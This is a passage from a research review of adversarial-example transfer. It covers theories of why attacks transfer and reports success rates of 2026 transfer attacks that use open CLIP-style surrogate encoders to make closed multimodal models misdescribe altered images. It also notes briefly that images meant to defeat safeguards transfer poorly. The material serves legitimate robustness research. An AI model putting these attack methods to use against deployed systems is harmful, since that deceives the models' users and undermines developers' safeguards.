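| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The first two results count only attacks that produce the chosen wrong label. All the networks had the same architecture, data and training method, so the weaknesses that Nakkiran found must come from the randomness of training. Engstrom and colleagues agree that some evasion points exploit such bugs, and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that the result strengthens the evidence linking transfer to useful features, because the points that don't transfer also don't teach a new network anything useful.

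The link is plausible, but Nakkiran's attack was designed to avoid anything the ten other networks shared, so its low transfer rate doesn't show how often ordinary attacks exploit bugs specific to one network.

### What changes with the training method

According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the sceptics in the Distill exchange replicated and extended the original findings. The paper examines whether non-robust features are real aspects of the world. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues proposed that a real feature should be useful under several training methods, not only supervised training, where a network learns from labels.

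Li and colleagues separated robust and non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues had, then trained networks on each without labels. One such method, contrastive learning, trains a network to give similar internal features to altered versions of the same image. On CIFAR-10, a simple classifier trained on the features learned this way kept 79% of its usual accuracy with the robust images and 43% with the non-robust ones. Across four training methods, the lowest figure for the non-robust images was 31%.

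They also report that evasion points hardly transfer between networks trained by these different methods. This suggests that training method, as well as data, determines which weaknesses networks share. But their diffusion model used a U-Net and their supervised classifier a ResNet-50, so architecture may explain part of the difference.

Research on adversarial training suggests that the training method affects whether classifiers share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared which regions of an image different classifiers were sensitive to. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed. Among the adversarially trained classifiers, plain projected gradient descent transferred about as well on average as the specialised OPS attack.

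Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object. This fits with Ilyas and colleagues' theory that adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, even though those features are still in the data.

### Same function, different insides

Two networks can share weaknesses without having similar internal weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that give identical outputs for every input. The second network's internal features are a rotated version of the first's, and its last layer compensates for the rotation. Any change to the input therefore affects both networks' outputs equally. But a change made directly to the first network's internal features usually won't work on the second. If the rotation is random and there are H internal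 features, the effect on the second network is on average about √(2/(πH)) as large as on the first, or 3.5% for H = 512, and is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Changes to the images fooled the other networks about as often as the networks they were designed for, or slightly less often. Changes to internal layers transferred much less, though changes to the first layer sometimes transferred partly.

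This refines the similar-weights argument. In a linear classifier, similar weights and similar responses to a change in the input are the same thing, but attacks can transfer between deep networks that respond similarly even if their weights differ. The ten networks had the same architecture and data, so the experiment can't show which of these made their responses similar.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the weaknesses to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of them must overlap. An attacker can then activate one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it.

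In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for ResNet-18s because they couldn't measure or control superposition in those networks.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition" includes transfer among the phenomena that superposition (a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so that they overlap) can explain, but none of its three main experiments measures transfer. On this explanation, attacks would transfer only if different networks made the same features overlap. The training data could cause this, since rarer features led to more superposition in the paper's small networks, but similar architectures could too.

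### Observations that would separate the explanations

Many experiments train the surrogate and the target on different samples from the same source. Attacks should then transfer whether the shared weaknesses come from the data, the architecture or the training method, so a high transfer rate doesn't show which is the cause. A more informative experiment changes one of the three and keeps the others the same.

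| What differs between surrogate and target | A large fall in transfer would point to | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which patterns predict the label | the data | A training set with fewer non-robust features gave a more robust network, but this didn't measure transfer |
| Architecture | the architecture | Class-average attacks fooled four types of model, the convolutional network least |
| Training method | the training method | Transfer was poor between supervised and self-supervised networks, but their architectures also differed |

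These comparisons also need a direct attack on each target as a baseline. Transfer could fall just because the new target is harder to fool, as the convolutional network may have been. If the direct attack works and the transferred one doesn't, the two models have different weaknesses.

The XOR experiment suggests a way to test all three causes on more realistic images. Researchers could add two faint patterns that each predict the label, then train several architectures with several methods on images with either pattern or both. Because they would know where the patterns are, they could check which one each attack changed. If models trained on the same pattern shared a weakness across architectures and training methods, the data would be the main cause. If models trained on both patterns relied on different ones depending on their architecture or training method, as the linear and quadratic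 models did, a defender could reduce transfer by choosing a model that relies on a less common pattern.

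## Do these regularities predict attacks on closed-weight frontier models?

A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the trained parameters private, so outsiders can only send it inputs and see its answers. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models are the best-known examples. They accept images as well as text, so an attacker can try to fool them with altered images, but they differ from the classifiers in the earlier experiments in several ways:

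- They answer in open-ended text. There is no fixed list of labels and no single decision boundary, so researchers need some way to judge whether an answer is wrong.
- The developer may resize, crop or compress an image before the model receives it, and outsiders don't know how.
- The attacker often wants the model to describe one particular thing that isn't in the picture, which is harder than causing any error.
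- Nobody outside the company can compute the model's gradients, find out how strongly it was regularized or inspect its training data.

Researchers therefore can't calculate gradient size or gradient alignment for these models. They can measure how often attacks succeed, and they can measure the classical predictors on open models and ask whether the same pattern plausibly holds for closed ones.

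### Altered images that closed models misdescribe

A multimodal model usually has an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers for the language model to process. The 2026 attacks use open encoders as surrogates, most often versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar numbers. The attacker slightly changes one photograph until the open encoders represent it much like a second, unrelated photograph. The surrogate therefore stands in for only the target's image encoder. Unlike the 2016 attacks on Amazon's and Google's services, these attacks don't use the target's answers to train the surrogate.

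*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested a transfer attack on 15 multimodal models with 1,000 pairs of photographs. The attack altered one photograph in each pair, using three CLIP encoders as surrogates and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Each target model then described the altered photograph and the other photograph in the pair, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success, which roughly means that the descriptions had the same main subject. The attack succeeded on 44.5% of pairs against GPT-5.4, 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6.

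*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports the tests on the newest closed models. Its attack, IAU-FOA, used the same budget, nearly the same scoring rule and five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, the DINOv2 encoder and the small open multimodal model InternVL3-1B. The table compares its success rates over 1,000 pairs with those of an earlier attack, MPCAttack, run on the same surrogates.

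| Target | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 61.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (August 2026) | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 75.6% | 68.3% |
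| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 81.2% | 71.3% |

The success rates are calculated over all pairs, including those where the altered image did not come close to fooling the surrogates. Two weak attacks in the same comparison averaged success rates of 0.1% and 0.6% against the six older closed models. The judge therefore rarely matched unrelated descriptions by accident, and nearly all the successes in the table are due to the attack.

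IAU-FOA's success rate averaged 75.0% on the six older models and 66.7% on the five tested in August. The drop doesn't show that newer models are harder to fool in general, because three of the five are GPT models, which had the lowest rates in both groups. Between successive versions, the rate fell by 8 to 14 points for GPT and by about 7 for Claude Opus, and rose by about 4 for Gemini Flash. Some of the attack's settings had also been chosen by testing them on the six older models, so the August results are the cleaner test. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 resisted the attack better because of a different encoder, different preprocessing or training against such attacks.

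Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report the highest average success rate, 77.1% across ten closed models, using only three CLIP encoders. Their attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. One altered image led six commercial models to describe a market scene that wasn't in the original photograph.

GPT-5.4 and Claude differ by about 4 points in these results, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 differ by 32 in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. A closed model's resistance to one attack is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another. Success rates for the same attack also differ between studies. M-Attack, an older method, fooled GPT-5.4 on 29.1% of pairs in one study and 23.4% in the other, although both used the same three types of CLIP encoder.

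### How the budget and the judge affect the rates

The perturbation budget mattered as much here as it did for digits and photographs. Yuan and colleagues varied it on 100 pairs and averaged the results over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

The headline rates therefore depend on a budget at which earlier image experiments already faced the objection that the changes damage the picture. That objection is weaker here, because damage alone would not make a model describe the attacker's chosen scene. But a large budget may leave faint visible traces of the second photograph, and a model that describes those traces isn't making quite the same mistake as one that describes a scene people can't see. Asking people to look for the second photograph in the altered image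 would help separate the two cases.

Measured success rates also depend on the scoring threshold. When Yuan and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success, the rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 44.5% to 75.4%. At that threshold, descriptions that share only a general theme can count as successes. The attacks ranked in the same order at all four thresholds the team tried, so the comparisons between attacks are more reliable than the rates.

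Hidden preprocessing seems to weaken these attacks without stopping them. The IAU-FOA paper applied six filters and clean-up methods to the altered images before submitting them. Average success on the six older closed models fell from 85.5% without a filter to 80.3% after JPEG compression and 58.7% after the most effective of the six, a network that reconstructs the image. These tests used 100 pairs, which must have been easier than average, since the same attack reached only 75.0% on all 1,000.

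Yuan and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answers made little difference to the attack's success rate, which changed from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. They infer that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the image before any reasoning starts. This would explain why a surrogate for the encoder alone is enough, but they couldn't observe the models' internal workings to confirm it.

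### Does similarity to the open encoders go with success?

The closest anyone has come to measuring alignment for these attacks is to compare how two encoders represent the same pictures. Nie and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs. Let X and Y hold two encoders' numbers for the same images, with one row per image and each column's average subtracted. Then

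CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 when the two encoders' numbers differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and near 0 when the encoders group the images in unrelated ways.

Nie and colleagues computed CKA on 1,000 captioned photographs for two CLIP encoders and two open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. Some pairs of layers just before the end were more similar than the final layers. Earlier attacks had matched only the final layer, so they designed one that matches several late layers. On closed models, it succeeded more than twice as often as M-Attack, which had an average success rate of 36.2% with the same surrogates.

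The results of Nie and colleagues fit the idea that attacks transfer better when they use what the surrogate and target have in common. But they measured similarity on two open models and attack success on closed ones. Their attack also added random variation to the surrogates and a penalty for disagreement among them, so the extra layers may account for only part of the gain. With only two open models, they couldn't test whether more similar targets are easier to fool.

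CKA also differs from gradient alignment. It compares encoders' responses to ordinary photographs, while an attack depends on their responses to small changes in an image. Two encoders could represent every ordinary photograph identically and still respond differently to a faint pattern that no ordinary photograph contains. Their CKA would be 1, but an attack using that pattern would not transfer.

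A target that uses the surrogate's own encoder, or a close relative, should be easier to fool. The targets in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) are suited to testing this, since LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder as the surrogate, and the other targets include three open models with different encoders. The IAU-FOA results on open models allow a rough test. The attack succeeded on 87.1% to 91.0% of pairs against LLaVA-1.6 and two InternVL3 models, which all have relatives among the surrogates, and on 82.1% to 86.6% against three models without such relatives.

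The gap is small, and it didn't hold for every attack. Among the six open models, M-Attack had its lowest success rate, 44.0%, on InternVL3-78B, even though one of its surrogates was a smaller InternVL3 model. A shared family name may be a poor guide to how similar two encoders are.

Gupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence on alignment between models' internal representations, also from open models. Images designed to make a model comply with harmful requests transferred between multimodal models only when the models represented images with very similar geometry, measured after the component that converts the image encoder's output into input for the language model. They also found some indication that text attacks on safeguards transfer better between models built on the same language model, which is weak evidence that similar internal representations are associated with transfer.

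The theorem in the IAU-FOA study isn't enough to predict attacks on closed models, because it assumes that the target's gradient favours correct matches between parts of the two images over wrong ones. The researchers say their proof doesn't establish this for any particular closed model. The theorem also covers a single ordinary gradient step, whereas the real attack takes 300 steps and uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Their small artificial example shows that the theorem's conditions can hold, but not that they hold for GPT or Claude.

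### Several surrogates, or smoother ones?

Using several surrogates is the classical advice with the most support here. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP encoders with the ViT-B/16 version alone, success fell sharply:

| Target | Three encoders | One encoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 14.0% |

The comparison changes more than the number of surrogates. The set of three includes a larger encoder trained on different data, and it might do well by itself. Testing each of the three alone would show how much of the benefit comes from combining them.

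The benefit of adding surrogates may level off quickly. The study with three CLIP encoders and the IAU-FOA study, which added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, both tested the same three older attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In all six comparisons, the success rates with three and five surrogates differed by at most 2.3 points. The two studies probably didn't use identical pairs of photographs, but a large benefit from the two extra surrogates should still have been noticeable.

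Experiments on open image classifiers suggest that the variety of surrogate models matters more than their number. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, four vision transformers misclassified an average of 22.8% of images altered using one convolutional network, and 54.4% when the attack used four convolutional networks of different designs. An attack that generated its own variants of a network averaged only 24.7%. Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from attacking up to seven CIFAR-10 networks at once, but those networks shared one design and differed only in their random seed.

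How the attacker weights the surrogates seems less important. On 100 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 80.0% with equal weights, 81.7% with random weights and 85.5% with a rule that adjusted the weights during the attack.

None of these studies properly tested smoother surrogates on closed models. Adversarial training made surrogates better for attacking other image classifiers, and adversarially trained versions of CLIP exist, but the main attacks all used ordinary encoders. The researchers smoothed the attack instead. IAU-FOA averaged each gradient over five versions of the image with different brightness and colour, which raised average success from 67.5% to 85.5%. This is consistent with the classical argument that averaging removes peculiarities of one surrogate, but averaging might also help by preparing the image for the target's unknown preprocessing.

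Filtering the gradient gave less consistent results. Yuan and colleagues removed some of the gradient's fine detail, on the theory that it is specific to the surrogate. The filter raised success on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but slightly lowered it on Gemini 3 Flash. On a panel of six models, average success was 62.8% without filtering, 69.0% at the best filter strength and 53.5% at the highest. They chose the strength using these results, so the 69.0% figure probably overstates the benefit.

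### Could shared training data explain the pattern?

Closed models from three companies failed on the same kinds of image, which suggests a common cause. The models may have learned from many of the same pictures and captions on the public web, or they may share a type of encoder or a training method. The companies don't disclose enough to distinguish these explanations.

Yuan and colleagues used three CLIP encoders as surrogates. Two came from OpenAI, and the third was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. The third encoder also differs in size and processes the image in smaller patches. Because of these differences, and because the attack combined all three encoders, the results don't show whether OpenAI's data or LAION-2B produced a better surrogate.

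The GPT models were among the hardest to fool in every study, even though the attacks were built largely on OpenAI's encoders. This is evidence against the explanation that models from the same developer share weaknesses because they were trained on similar data. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI may have trained its current encoders on very different images or protected them in ways that other companies haven't.

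### Failures that the classical predictors would miss

The IAU-FOA comparison ran seven attacks with the same surrogates, budget and targets. Their average success rates on the six older closed models ranged from 0.1% to 75.0%, so someone who had tested only the weakest attacks would have concluded that closed models were safe. The attacks optimise somewhat different losses, so their gradients aren't identical, but it would be hard to explain such a wide range by how well the models' gradients align at the original image, because the models were the same for every attack.

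The same problem affects conclusions about particular models. The open model Gemma-3-27B was the hardest target in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, whose attack succeeded on only 28.0% of pairs. Even that figure may be too high. Four weak attacks succeeded on 9% to 16% of pairs against Gemma but on at most 2% against the other open models, so the judge may have scored many of Gemma's descriptions as similar whatever the image showed. A control with unaltered images is needed to tell how much of the 28.0% is transfer.

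Images designed to defeat safeguards have transferred much less reliably than images designed to cause misdescriptions. Gupta and colleagues report that two earlier studies found that such images didn't transfer between open multimodal models. A possible reason is that a misdescription only requires two encoders to assign the altered image a similar meaning, whereas defeating a safeguard depends on exactly how the language model responds to the encoder's output. The experiments here don't test this explanation, but they do show that a 77% success rate at changing descriptions is a poor predictor of an attacker's chances of changing what a model is willing to do.

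Hardening the target can also make it very difficult to obtain a chosen wrong answer. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the strongest targeted attack using a ResNet-50 surrogate made an ordinary Swin transformer output the chosen label 84.3% of the time. It succeeded 0.2% of the time against an adversarially trained classifier and 2.9% of the time against a system that cleans images with a diffusion model. If a company used similar defences in its encoder, the attacks on its model might fail for reasons unrelated to how well the surrogates copy it. But the benchmark attack used an ordinary surrogate, and an adversarially trained one might work better.

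The tests also cover only descriptions of natural photographs. Yuan and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for screenshots full of text or for line drawings, and they leave question answering and longer conversations to future work.

### Testing the predictors on a large open model

The effect of the budget has the clearest support on closed models, followed by the benefit of using several different surrogates. The evidence that similar representations help transfer is from open models. Gradient alignment, gradient size, loss variability and target regularization have not been tested on closed models, because measuring each one requires access to the target or to many retrained versions of a surrogate. An outsider could still estimate boundary distance by querying the model, as with a classifier, but would have to repeat each query because the model's answers can vary.

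A large open-weight model could provide the missing measurements. Kimi K2.5 is a candidate, since Yuan and colleagues already fooled it on 69.0% of pairs without using its parameters. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Treat the model as closed. Alter 1,000 images using each of several open encoders separately and in groups, and record which ones change its descriptions. Include unaltered images and random noise of the same size as controls.
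2. Use the model's parameters to compute its input gradient for each image, and measure how well it aligns with each surrogate's gradient, both at the original image and along the path the attack takes.
3. Attack the model directly with the same budget, and divide the success of each transferred attack by the success of the direct one.
4. Check whether alignment predicts this ratio better than CKA or the surrogate's size does.
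5. Retrain the model's encoder with stronger regularization or adversarial training, keep the language model fixed, and repeat the measurements.

Repeating the first four steps on ten open models with ten surrogates would give 100 pairs, as many as Demontis and colleagues had for digits and Android apps. Training one encoder design on separate image collections would test the data explanation in the same framework.

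Extending the results to closed models would still rely on analogy, since an open model may lack the closed models' preprocessing and filters. Researchers could test the analogy by using open models to predict which surrogates will work best on a closed model, and publishing the prediction before running the attacks. If the surrogates' alignment with a range of open models failed to predict their ranking on GPT, Claude and Gemini, the classical account would be missing something important about those systems.
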